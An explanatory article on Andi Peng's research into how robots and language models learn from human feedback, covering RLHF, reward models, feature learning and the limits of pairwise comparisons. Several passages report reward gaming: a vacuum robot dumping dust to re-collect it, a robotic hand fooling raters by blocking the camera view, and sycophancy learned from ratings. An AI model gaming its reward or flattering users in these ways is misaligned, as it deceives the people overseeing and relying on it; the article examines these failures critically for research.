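# Andi Peng on the limits of RLHF and of learning from human feedback

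## How AI systems learn from human feedback, and where Peng's views are recorded

Andi Peng is an AI researcher who studied robot learning at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), helped train the Claude language models at Anthropic and co-founded the company humans&. Much of her research is about how a machine can learn what a person wants from the little the person tells it. For example, someone shows a robot a task a few times or picks the better of two chatbot answers, and a training algorithm has to turn that feedback into behaviour that suits the person in situations the feedback didn't cover.

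Peng spoke publicly about alignment in April 2022, as a doctoral student on a panel at the Yale Cyber Leadership Forum. According to Yale Daily News' *Yale Cyber Leadership Forum hosts discussion on AI ethics and safety* (2022), she said that her field was grappling with how to "align the intended objectives of our users" with the objectives of the systems that researchers have trained. Answering an audience question, she told the story of an early cleaning robot whose designers had trained it to maximise the amount of dust it vacuumed. In a house, the robot vacuumed up dust, dumped it out and vacuumed it up again, because that raised the total. She added that unclean or biased data make this communication problem worse. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig tell much the same story as a hypothetical in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, so it is probably better treated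 as an illustration than as a historical account.

The problem in the story is the reward function, the rule that gives each behaviour a number for how good it is. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm tries out behaviours and shifts the policy (the part of the system that chooses what to do or say in each situation) towards those that score well. The robot was scored on the dust it collected, but its designers wanted a clean floor. A higher score means a cleaner floor as long as the robot only vacuums, but not once it can also dump dust. The designers could patch the rule, say by subtracting whatever the robot drops, but the patched rule still wouldn't protect a vase in the robot's way. Learning from people is an attempt to avoid this patching. People show or judge behaviour, and an algorithm learns from their examples and judgements.

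### Demonstrations and inverse reinforcement learning

The most direct way to teach a machine a task is to demonstrate it. In imitation learning, an engineer records what a person did in each situation and trains the policy to choose the same action in the same situation. For a robot arm that puts cups in a cupboard, the record might pair camera images with arm movements. The method is appealing because it needs no reward function, but the policy therefore copies movements without any measure of what they were for. If the arm drifts a few centimetres off the demonstrated path, it reaches a position that no demonstration covers. Its next movement is then less reliable and may take it further off. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those in which it is used.

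Inverse reinforcement learning goes after the purpose. It infers a reward function from a person's demonstrated behaviour, and a policy can then train against that function. A common version describes each behaviour by its features, meaning properties that may matter to the person, and adds them up:

r(behaviour) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

Each f measures one of the k features, and each weight w sets how much that feature counts for or against a behaviour. The algorithm starts with initial weights, works out which behaviour they favour, compares it with what the person did, and adjusts the weights until the demonstrations are good choices under them. Suppose a person carrying coffee across a desk always swings wide of a laptop. Imitation learning reproduces the path of the arm, while inverse reinforcement learning can produce a negative weight on closeness to the laptop, which still applies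 after someone moves the laptop.

All of this depends on "closeness to the laptop" being among the features. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues make the general point that one has to determine which features are relevant before deciding how they should enter the reward. Methods that learn both at once, for instance with deep networks, often produce brittle reward functions that react to irrelevant details. Peng and colleagues argue that people can often learn from a handful of demonstrations because they have strong prior beliefs about what matters. Peng is the first of the paper's seven authors.

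Even with the right features, the coffee demonstration doesn't show why the person took that path. They may have been avoiding the laptop or the papers beside it, or may simply find the path comfortable. Feedback like this is under-specified because it fits several different reward functions equally well.

Demonstrations also require someone who can perform the task. When a task is hard to perform, people can still judge an agent's attempts. On the podcast TalkRL, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah listed comparisons, in which a person watches two videos of an agent and says which is better, and corrections, in which the person picks a moment and names a better action. He also complained that researchers had developed many of these algorithms but tended to create a new environment for each test instead of comparing methods on a standard benchmark. This makes results from separate papers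 hard to compare.

### RLHF step by step

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to score well on a reward model, which is an estimate of the reward function learned from people's judgments. In language models, RLHF is part of post-training, which turns a model trained on text into an assistant. Engineers usually start with a model already trained on example answers.

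They then collect pairwise comparisons, in which the starting model produces two answers to the same prompt and a person says which is better. They ask for comparisons because, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Raters can often also indicate how strongly they prefer an answer. One common scale has five points, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and Anthropic's early work used eight points, which rules out ties. In that work, as in others, the researchers still reduced each rating to a binary signal before training the reward model. If both answers are wrong, the person picks the less bad one.

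Models write differently, so Lambert recommends collecting comparisons between outputs of the model being trained or a closely related one. A team therefore has to collect data more than once, and he cites 14 stages of collection for Meta's Llama 2. His example of a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000. The data typically arrives weekly for about six weeks, and the buyer can expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones.

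The comparisons then have to become scores. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A and B are the two answers, r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for them, exp is the exponential function, and P is the probability that a person picks A. If the scores are equal, that probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point higher, 88% for two points and 95% for three. The formula thus allows for inconsistent choices and predicts the most inconsistency when two answers are close in quality.

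Fitting the reward model means finding scores under which the choices people really made come out as probable. Training does this by making the following loss as small as possible:

Loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r(Cᵢ) − r(Dᵢ))))]

N is the number of comparisons and i counts through them. Cᵢ is the answer the person chose in comparison i, and Dᵢ is the one they rejected. The expression in square brackets is the Bradley-Terry probability of the choice the person made, log is the natural logarithm, and Σ adds up the results. If the reward model scores answer A two points higher than answer B, the comparison adds 0.13 to the sum when the person chose A and 2.13 when they chose B. Training adjusts the scores much more in the second case.

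The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding ten points to the scores of both answers to a prompt doesn't change the probability, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. Each binary choice also provides at most one bit of information and doesn't include the reason for the choice. Lambert calls the data "sparse in count relative to the complexity it begins to represent", and a similar difficulty recurs throughout Peng's research.

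Reinforcement learning comes last. The policy, which here is the language model itself, produces answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without any restraint this invites the dust-dumping robot back in. The reward model is only an estimate, and it rests on comparisons between answers of the kind that the starting model produces. An answer quite unlike those may get a high score by accident, and training will then find it and repeat it. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

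training score = r(y) − β log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

Here y is an answer, π(y) is the probability that the policy in training produces it, and π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model would have produced it. β sets how heavily drift from the starting model counts. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to produce y, the penalty is 2.3β. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A large β keeps the policy close to the starting model, so it learns less from the feedback, while a small β lets it drift towards answers that the reward model overrates.

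The penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward model but doesn't repair the model. Some faults come from the comparisons themselves. Lambert mentions people's tendency to judge an answer by its opening, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of truth. Long answers and certain formatting also win more often than they should, though he considers these biases easier to detect and reduce during training.

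### Peng's career and the record of her views

Peng graduated from Yale in 2018. According to the news page she kept until May 2024, she began doctoral research at MIT in September 2020, with Pulkit Agrawal as her adviser, and started internships at FAIR, Facebook's AI research lab, in May 2021, the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab in June 2023 and the Boston Dynamics AI Institute in September 2023. She started at Anthropic in May 2024. *Andi Peng*, an undated profile from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, describes her as leading national security safety evaluations there while still a PhD student. The news report *Humans&, a ‘human-centric’ AI startup founded by Anthropic, xAI, Google alums* credits her with work on reinforcement learning and post-training for Claude 3.5 through 4.5. Particle's *Humans& Lands $480 Million Seed at $4.48 Billion Valuation* puts the founding of humans&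 in September 2025, while Bowden (2026), in *New AI Startup Humans& Raises $480M Seed at $4.8B Valuation*, called the company three months old on 21 January 2026, when its first big funding round made the news. Peng left on 29 July 2026.

Peng's views on human feedback are recorded mainly in papers, nearly all of them co-authored. Her publication list up to May 2024 has 18 titles. Several are about bias in hiring, attacks by Boko Haram and greenhouse-gas accounting, which have little to do with robots or feedback. Her run of papers on robots and what people want from them begins around 2022.

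The papers on which Peng is first author are the best guide to her own thinking, since in this field the first author normally does most of the work. Even in those papers, the ideas are partly shared. Andreea Bobu and Julie Shah, for example, co-wrote both the paper on relevant features and *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023), by Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, which Peng presented that July at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The large joint papers are weaker evidence of her views. She is one of many co-authors on a 2023 survey of RLHF's problems and on *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, a preprint from the same year. Her name on them is a fair sign that she agreed with the text in general, but readers can't tell from it which arguments were hers.

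Quotations in the press are Peng's alone, but they are short and chosen by reporters. Yale Daily News covered the 2022 panel, and MIT News ran a story on the ICML paper. Interviews with the national and business press date from the launch of humans&. Metz's New York Times article, *An A.I. Start-Up Says It Wants to Empower Workers, Not Replace Them*, touches on why she left Anthropic, and an interview with Crunchbase News covers how the company would spend its money.

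Peng's news page also lists several talks. In May 2023 she spoke at a Yale event on AI, ethics and society, and appeared with Congressman Bill Foster at a fireside chat organised by the insurance broker Aon. That July she gave an interview to The Inside View, an AI podcast, at the machine learning conference ICML. In February 2024 she spoke at UC Berkeley and at the robot learning seminar of Mila, the Montreal AI institute. For May 2024 the page lists her on a panel at ICLR, another machine learning conference, in a workshop on representational alignment, the extent to which people and machines represent a task using the same features. No recording or transcript of the Yale talk, the Inside View interview or the Mila seminar seems to be public. The podcast's audio feed has several interviews about other ICML papers from that summer, but none with Peng.

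## Robots that miss what people care about, 2022 to 2024

A robot can copy every demonstration correctly and still learn the wrong features. Peng's work on human feedback starts from this failure, and her usual example is a mug. In MIT EECS's *A faster way to teach a robot*, an article that Zewe (2023) wrote for MIT News, a factory-trained household robot fails to pick up its new owner's mug, which has an unusual picture on it. The owner could demonstrate the task with a white mug, but the movements would be the same whether the rule was "reach for the mug" or "reach for the white thing". A robot that learns the second rule reproduces the demonstration perfectly but fails on a red mug.

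Peng told MIT News that when robots trained in this way fail, "we don't really know why", and people tend to start over. She wanted the robot to show why it failed so that the user could respond. The obvious alternative is to collect more examples, but she objected to the effort: "I don't want to have to demonstrate with 30,000 mugs."

### Asking the user what the robot should ignore

Some of the information a robot lacks is about the person it serves. One owner of a glass mug may want the robot to treat it like any other mug, while another may think of it as a cup and not want it when they ask for a mug. The robot's makers can't know which owner they are building for, so in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng, the first author, and colleagues designed a system that asks the owner.

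Suppose the robot crashes while fetching the glass mug. The user marks the attempt as a failure and demonstrates the task once in the same scene. The system then edits the scene, changing properties such as an object's material or colour or removing the object altogether, and runs the unchanged policy in each edited version. It searches for the smallest edit that makes the policy act as the user did:

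minimise the number of changed properties, subject to |aₜ(edited scene) − aₜ(user)| < ε at every step t

Here aₜ is the action at step t, and ε sets how closely the two actions have to match. The result is a counterfactual, which shows what would have had to be different for the robot to succeed. In this case, if the mug had been ceramic, the robot would have fetched it.

That shows the user which property made the policy fail, but the user still has to tell the system whether the property should matter, after seeing the failed and the successful attempt. If the user says material is irrelevant, the system copies their one demonstration with every other material available to it, keeps the actions the same, and retrains the policy on the copies. It makes no copies if the user says material matters.

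The researchers tried this in three simulated environments. In the simplest, an agent moves to a coloured goal. In Minigrid, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal behind it. In VIMA, a robot arm puts one object on another, with 29 possible shapes and 81 possible colours. The test scenes differed from the training scenes in an object's properties, the presence of a distracting object, or something no edit could explain, such as the goal's location.

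A pilot study in VIMA suggested that people need to see counterfactuals to pick out the properties relevant to a task. Five participants tried without them, and none did better than chance. Two listed too many properties because they weren't sure what affected the robot. The other three listed too few. For example, when the task was to put an object on a blue pan, they chose the goal's colour and forgot that the goal might have had another shape.

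The main study had 20 participants, who gave 240 responses. They identified the changed property significantly more often after seeing a counterfactual (p < 0.001 in every environment), and the gain was largest in VIMA. Participants seem to have answered first without the counterfactual and then with it, so some of the gain might come from taking a second look. Peng told MIT EECS, "Humans are so good at this type of counterfactual reasoning." Together with the pilot, the result suggests a narrower conclusion, that people are good at checking an explanation they are given but much worse at coming up with one.

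The evidence that this feedback improves robots is less direct, because no participant retrained a policy. The demonstrations were automated, and the researchers simulated the human-guided runs. In those runs, they varied the right property as often as participants had named it and a random one the rest of the time. They compared these runs with random variation and with perfect feedback, and more accurate feedback led to better policies.

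They also checked whether people adapt their answers to the goal. When the goal made a property relevant, as "go to the blue object" does with color, participants correctly rejected counterfactuals that changed that property, such as one with a red object, 79% of the time. In the other 21% of cases, the system would have trained the robot to ignore something the goal required. The experimenters assigned these goals, so the figure measures how well people apply an instruction and is only weak evidence of how well they can report their own wishes.

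The method needs a list of the properties that might change and an image editor that can change them. It finds counterfactuals by brute force, which gets harder in a cluttered kitchen. The user can tell it that one colour or every colour is acceptable, but not that blue and green are acceptable and red isn't.

### When the robot and the person see different tasks

Peng told MIT EECS that the aim of this work was "a good, human-like representation at an abstract level". A few months earlier, she, Andreea Bobu and colleagues had set out the general version of that idea in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (2023), to which Bobu and Peng contributed equally. The review covers more than 100 papers and argues that many failures in robot learning come from representation misalignment, a mismatch between the features the robot has learned and the features the person uses.

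The paper measures alignment roughly as follows:

alignment = −min_F Σₛ ‖Fᵀφ_R(s) − φ_H(s)‖² − λ · dim(φ_R)

φ_R(s) stands for the robot's features in situation s and φ_H(s) for the person's. F is a linear transformation, in effect a table of weights, that tries to rebuild the person's features from the robot's. The sum adds up the squared errors over all situations, dim(φ_R) counts the robot's features, and λ is the penalty for each one.

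A person carrying coffee may care about the cup's distance from a laptop and about keeping it upright. If the robot represents only the distance, no choice of F can recover the tilt, and the error stays large. If it represents distance, tilt and the colour of the tablecloth, the error is zero, but the tablecloth colour adds λ to the penalty. The penalty exists because an irrelevant feature might happen to correlate with good behaviour in training and mislead the robot later. Bobu and colleagues restrict F to linear transformations because a complicated one would take many human labels to learn. They also want representations that people can inspect.

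The dust-collecting robot from Peng's 2022 panel also appears in this paper, but here the problem starts with the representation. If the amount of dust collected is the only feature, no weight on it can express "cover the whole house" or "don't add dust to the floor".

More data of the same kind may not help. People give feedback based on their own features, but the learning algorithm interprets it using the robot's. If the robot lacks a feature that people use, the algorithm has to attribute every further demonstration to something else. A robot that works directly from camera images has the relevant information, but the images also contain many accidental patterns, and another hundred demonstrations with white mugs would not remove them.

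Bobu and colleagues accept that enough varied data would solve this in theory. They doubt that anyone can collect it for every person, home and task, because good performance across varied tests can take thousands of demonstrations per task. They think a better-structured representation always takes more human effort, whether people give demonstrations, define features or design training exercises.

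Little direct evidence supports the framework, since few researchers had measured alignment. In one experiment the paper reviews, features that a person taught one at a time had a third of the alignment error of raw observations, but the advantage disappeared when the learned features were noisy. The paper also offers no practical way to optimise its formula.

Robot datasets have since grown a great deal, but the problem has persisted through at least some of that growth. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces poor generalisation in policies trained on large pooled datasets to little variety within each sub-dataset and large differences between them. If one laboratory films a single task against a single background, a policy can recognise the task from the background. This supports Bobu and Peng's doubts about relying on the quantity of data. Better data could still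 help, and later studies have proposed changes to the training data as well as fixes that need no retraining.

### Using a language model to supply the features

People already know that a mug's colour rarely affects how to pick it up, so they don't need 30,000 mugs to learn how. In three 2024 papers with Peng as first author, she and her colleagues tried to get this background knowledge from a language model.

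In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) start with an instruction such as "bring me a fruit". Their system turns the camera image into a list of objects and properties, and GPT-4 answers yes or no to whether each type of object or colour is relevant. The system then blanks out the irrelevant parts of the image, and the policy learns from the masked demonstrations. An apple and an orange can now lead to the same action, and a drill beside them is no longer visible.

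The main result is that a language model saved people time by picking the relevant features for them. Its choices led to policies about as good as those based on features that eighteen participants picked by hand, with significantly less work from the user (p < 0.001). Both approaches beat ordinary imitation learning at every number of demonstrations from 10 to 50. However, the simulator supplied perfect object labels, and the paper's first three authors had decided which objects counted as, say, "something to drink water out of". The test therefore rewarded agreement with the researchers' common sense, which GPT-4 could be expected to share.

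The team also ran the method on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. After one demonstration per task, Spot could fetch fruit and throw away drinks, including kinds of object that weren't in the demonstration. Most failures came from the software that captions the images. Peng told MIT News, in *Natural language boosts LLM performance in coding, planning, and robotics*, that language models can "build important world knowledge for a robot". The same article notes that some behaviours are hard to put into words, and the method can only keep features that it can pick out in an image and name.

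An instruction can also leave out something the user cares about. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a user who asks a robot to throw away a can. In the demonstrations, the user steers the robot straight past a shirt on the floor but around a drill, a detour the instruction doesn't explain. Their system looks for pairs of demonstrations like this, describes both scenes to GPT-4, and asks it for preferences that might explain the difference, with a probability for each.

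It then calculates the entropy of those probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Two guesses with probabilities of 90% and 10% give an entropy (H) of 0.33 using natural logarithms, while four equally likely guesses give 1.39. The system adopts the most likely preference (for example, "avoid electronics") when H is below the researchers' threshold of 1.0, and asks the user when H is above it.

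In a study with 12 participants and personal preferences such as a favourite food, policies that used people's answers to questions about their preferences did better than policies that used the language model's best guess. They also did significantly better (p < 0.05) than the strongest alternative, the earlier method, which ignores unstated preferences. So guessing a personal preference seems to have been no better than ignoring it. For common preferences, such as avoiding hot objects, the researchers let the model guess, and they found a significant improvement in only four of nine simulated tasks.

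The entropy check catches cases where the language model is uncertain, but it misses those where the model is confident about what most people want and wrong about the particular user. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that text from the internet doesn't represent human preferences worldwide.

### ALGAE and the missing human

The third paper, *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, moves from imitation to reward functions. Its method, ALGAE, starts with an incomplete set of features and uses inverse reinforcement learning to weight them. It computes the best path under that reward and gives GPT-4o both the path and the user's demonstration. GPT-4o generates one feature that could explain why the demonstration is better, such as distance from a laptop, and the code to compute it. ALGAE adds the feature, learns the weights again, and repeats until the robot's path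 is close enough to the user's.

In one set of tests, Peng and colleagues had a simulated arm carry a cup of coffee and then moved the relevant objects. A score of 1 means the best possible path and 0 the worst:

| Method | Avoid the laptop | Stay near the table | Keep the cup upright | Avoid the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Language model lists the features at once | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
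| Language model also sets the weights | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Reward learned from all raw measurements | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Random path | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

The laptop result is the clearest success. ALGAE's lead in staying near the table is within the margin of error, and it only ties with the best alternative in avoiding the person. Comparing paths seems to help mainly by keeping out irrelevant features, since language models that listed everything at once tended to include too many. ALGAE's advantage grew on a real Spot robot in a cluttered room.

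ALGAE uses a language model to find missing features "without any human input", according to its abstract. This is in tension with Peng's earlier position. In 2023, she and her colleagues argued that users are uniquely placed to recognise what matters in their own tasks, and she and Bobu called for people to give input on the representation directly.

The conflict is smaller than the abstract suggests, because ALGAE still needs a person's demonstrations and some way to decide when the robot's path is good enough. In the simulations, the researchers decided this by comparing paths on the true features, which no real robot would have. They write that ideally a human would judge the behaviour at this point, but leave that test to future work. They also concede that ALGAE only works when the language model's predictions match what the user wants.

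I think these papers best support having the language model propose features and the person confirm or correct them.

ALGAE doesn't test that arrangement, and the study of unstated preferences, where asking beat guessing, comes closest to doing so.

Robots can also adapt after deployment without asking anyone. In *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026), an agent predicts the outcome of each action, compares the prediction with what happened, and updates its estimate of how its surroundings behave, while the rest of the network stays fixed. A robot might learn this way that a mug is heavier than expected, but it wouldn't learn whether its owner counts a glass cup as a mug.

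The need for people to name features has seemed easier to remove. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) criticises earlier work, some of it Bobu's, for depending on hand-defined features or on simple inputs such as positions. It instead uses people's preferences between behaviours to shape how the robot processes images. Users no longer have to describe features in words, but the robot has to infer from their choices alone which features mattered to them.

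## What pairwise comparisons leave out, 2022 to 2024

A machine can learn what matters to people from their choices only if they chose on that basis. People also choose out of bias, or because they took advice. Peng studied both in a 2019 hiring experiment, when she was at Microsoft Research. She published the results as the first of five authors in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022).

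### Bias and advice in a hiring experiment

Each participant read eight short biographies and picked the four people who worked in a given occupation. The other four worked in a similar occupation that is easily confused with it, such as paralegal with attorney. The researchers used six occupations, with 200 sets of biographies for each, and balanced men and women. An unbiased participant should therefore recognise the right men and the right women equally often.

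Some participants worked alone, while others saw recommendations from one of three programs. The first picked at random. The second, a "bag-of-words" classifier, weighed the words in a biography but ignored their order. The third was a small neural network, which can pick up more complicated patterns. The screen looked the same for all three and gave no reasons for the recommendations.

| | Alone | Random advice | Neural network | Bag-of-words |
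|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct picks, range over six occupations | 52–61% | 52–61% | 61–70% | 66–75% |
| Gender gap, paralegals | +9* | +7 | +3 | +15* |
| Gender gap, teachers | +10* | +3 | +2 | +7 |
| Gender gap, surgeons | −6 | −13* | −3 | −16* |
| Followed the advice when it was wrong | – | 56–67% | 50–66% | 70–81% |

The gender gap is the percentage of the right women that participants picked minus the same percentage for men. An asterisk marks a significant gap (p < 0.01).

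Advice from either trained program made people more accurate in every occupation, though they still did worse than the programs alone (78–89%). The effect on bias depended on the program. With the neural network's advice, no significant gap remained in any occupation. With the bag-of-words classifier's advice, participants favoured female paralegals and male surgeons, as the classifier did.

The neural network showed significant gaps in three of the six occupations when it worked alone, although the paper describes it as unbiased. The results therefore don't establish that an unbiased adviser makes people less biased. Peng and colleagues suggest that people followed the bag-of-words classifier more because its logic is easier to grasp, but that is a guess, since participants never saw its logic. The classifier's mistakes may have looked more plausible.

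The experiment studied decisions, and nobody trained a model on the participants' choices. It is still relevant to RLHF because raters also choose between texts, and a reward model fitted to biased choices will learn the bias.

### What better practice can fix

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) warns that models may amplify raters' implicit biases. It cites the hiring study for this, although that study didn't test amplification. Peng is one of the survey's 32 authors.

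The survey traces most of its 23 problems to the human feedback, the reward model or the policy, and two to training the reward model and the policy together. It calls 13 of the problems tractable, meaning that better methods could address them within RLHF, and 10 fundamental, meaning that overcoming them would take a method that is no longer RLHF.

| Part of RLHF | A tractable problem | A fundamental problem |
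|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Raters make careless mistakes | Raters can't judge very hard tasks well |
| Reward model | Testing a reward model is difficult and expensive | One reward function can't represent people who disagree |
| Policy | Training makes outputs less varied | A policy can pursue the wrong goal in new situations, even after correct rewards |

In one of the survey's examples, researchers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object, using raters who saw only flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because the raters couldn't tell this from grasping. The survey classifies this problem as tractable because showing raters more of the scene would help. In another study, people checking summaries missed over half of the critical errors even with unlimited time. The survey considers that kind of failure fundamental because human ability is limited. Casper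 and colleagues admit that the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems isn't sharp.

The trade-off between feedback that is rich and feedback that is easy to collect is among the fundamental problems. Comparisons are easy to collect, but they don't record how much better the winner was. Suppose a rater always values behaviour A at 1. The rater values behaviour B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks its value in the other 60% and counts it as 0. The rater's own scores for B average 4, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons. A Bradley-Terry reward model would then score A about 0.4 points above B.

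Asking for a number instead would reveal B's advantage, but raters find numbers harder to give and are less consistent when they give them. Corrections take skill and effort. A sentence of explanation can carry the most information, but someone has to turn it into a reward, and in 2023 researchers hadn't yet applied the relevant techniques to large language models. Richer feedback will probably always take raters more effort, though interpreting it is now easier because language models can do much of that work.

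Reward models also lose information when people disagree. In three studies that the survey cites, raters agreed with one another or with the researchers between 63% and 77% of the time. Standard reward modelling treats the disagreements as noise. Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. The reward model again scores short answers about 0.4 points higher, just as it would if everyone had a mild preference for them.

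Reinforcement learning can then make a model almost always follow the preference of a modest majority. If the starting model writes short and long answers equally often, and the penalty for drifting from it has a β of 0.1, the best-scoring policy writes short answers 98% of the time, even though 40% of people like long ones.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge in the survey's appendix that this limitation applies to AI alignment in general, since no single system can satisfy people with conflicting wishes. RLHF makes it worse by hiding the conflict inside one score. They still don't call for abandoning RLHF, which they credit with letting people communicate goals without writing a reward function by hand. They want developers to combine it with other safety measures and to disclose how they selected raters and modelled disagreement.

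### One choice, several possible reasons

Even careful raters who all agree can leave the reward function under-specified. Suppose an answer has two features, correctness and brevity, and each is either present (1) or absent (0). Answer A is correct and brief, or (1,1), while B is neither, or (0,0). A person picks A. Now consider answer C, which is correct but long (1,0), and D, which is brief but wrong (0,1):

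| Weights on correctness and brevity | Probability that A beats B | Probability that C beats D |
|---|---|---|
| (2,0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (0,2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| (1,1) | 0.88 | 0.50 |

All three sets of weights explain the choice of A equally well, and a thousand more choices between A and B wouldn't distinguish between them. But they make very different predictions about C and D. A policy trained on the second set would write brief, wrong answers.

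One more answer, about which feature mattered, would settle which of the three sets of weights is right. A comparison of C with D would help less, and someone would have to think of showing that pair. If the three sets were equally likely at the start, a single choice of C would raise the probability of the first to 59%, leave the third at 33% and cut the second to 8%.

### Asking which features mattered

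In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) criticize RLHF itself. Peng is the first of four authors. They argue that when people compare only whole examples, information about which features matter and why is lost. In their main example, a chef may want mushrooms that taste good, while a collector wants ones that look exotic. Their method keeps the comparison and adds questions to it.

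The first addition is a comparison of each feature. After choosing between two mushrooms, a person also says whether they prefer the size of A or B, the colour of A or B, and so on. The reward model learns from both kinds of answer:

loss = (1 − α) · whole-example loss + α · feature loss

The whole-example loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The feature loss applies the same formula to each feature's score and adds up the results. The parameter α sets how much the feature answers count, and 0.5 worked best. This version doesn't require anyone to say which features are relevant.

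In the second addition, the person describes what mattered to their choice, and the method treats every feature they leave out as irrelevant. It then swaps the values of those features between the two examples and keeps the person's choice the same. The word "pragmatic" in the title comes from linguistics, where it refers to what speakers convey beyond their literal words.

Suppose the person who chose A over B says that only correctness mattered. Swapping the brevity values turns (1,1) and (0,0) into (1,0) and (0,1), which gives the missing comparison between C and D, with C as the winner, without asking the person for it. With six features, one choice can yield up to 15 extra comparisons if the person says that only two mattered. Peng and colleagues swap only the values that appear in the pair, because a feature that didn't matter in this choice may matter in another.

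They first tested the method on an image-based task in which a user teaches a machine which mushrooms to pick. Each mushroom had six features, such as colour and smell, and each feature had three possible values. One, three or all six features affected the reward, and a simulated user gave perfect answers. The researchers measured how much probability the learned reward gave to the best mushroom. The full method needed the fewest comparisons to learn an accurate reward, and ordinary RLHF comparisons did worst. Each addition also helped on its own. The advantage was largest when few features mattered, which the researchers think is typical of real preferences.

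The text task was choosing flights, with eight features such as price and number of stops. Its descriptions were written by people in an earlier study, one of whom wrote, "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 turned each description into a list of relevant features. Across 20 reward functions, the full method again learned faster than comparisons alone. The paper shows this in learning curves but doesn't give a single figure for how much faster.

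In a final experiment, 36 people did the mushroom task, 12 for each type of question, and each answered 30 queries. Reward models trained on their answers showed the same pattern as in the simulation.

The effect on effort is less clear. People who compared every feature found it harder to describe their preferences than people who made only whole-example comparisons (p = 0.02), and they took longer (p = 0.03). People who compared every feature and also described what mattered showed no significant increase in difficulty (p = 0.43), time (p = 0.41) or frustration (p = 0.19). Peng and colleagues conclude that descriptions are a more natural way to give feedback. But this group had more to do than the group that only compared features, and groups of 12 are too small to rule out a real increase in effort.

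### Objections to asking for reasons

The practical objection is that quick comparisons may be more useful than slow explanations. If raters can make several comparisons in the time it takes to explain one, the extra comparisons might recover the same information. Peng and colleagues counted how many examples each method needed, which favours the method that collects more information per example. A test that gave each method the same amount of rater time would be fairer.

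Stated reasons can also be wrong. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between AI answers and then explain their choices. In four trials per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had picked. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant had chosen a sensible answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, but then praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

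Wu also describes an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. People choosing among four identical pairs of stockings preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned its position.

This is a serious problem for the swapping step, which multiplies any mistake. If someone names only correctness but was also swayed by brevity, the method creates false comparisons in which brevity has no effect. The mushroom study couldn't detect such errors, because the researchers assigned the preferences, as they had assigned the goals in Peng's 2023 robot study.

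Wu's results don't support plain comparisons either. His participants agreed with the existing labels in a widely used Anthropic dataset only 56% of the time. People who can't recognise their own choice a moment later may not have had a firm preference.

A third weakness is that every test used a simple reward, a weighted sum in which each feature counts separately. Such a reward can't express a preference for short answers to simple questions but detailed tutorials. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about any particular feature of balls. They also concede that features of text are hard to swap. One can change a mushroom's colour, but moving the toxicity of one answer into another means rewriting both.

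### After pairwise comparison

By 2026, developers had several other sources of reward. For mathematics and code, a program can often check an answer against a known solution or run tests on it. These rewards don't depend on a rater's taste, but they only work where a program can test for success.

AI feedback replaces some of the human raters with a model, but the model still ranks responses. When Anthropic announced a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it explained that Claude uses this written statement of its values to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses.

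Rubrics use a different format, a list of criteria for a good answer, and a language model usually judges whether an answer meets them. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) write the reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. A rubric for a medical question might give points for naming the right drug and for mentioning its side effects. Peng's extra question was meant to collect an explicit statement of what matters. A rubric also provides one, but an expert or a language model typically writes it in advance. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a checkable reward as a rubric with a single criterion.

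According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most providers still depend heavily on RLHF, though they disclose little about their methods. Some newer methods also rely on comparisons. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses people's choices between pairs of answers to train both the model that writes the rubric and the one that applies it.

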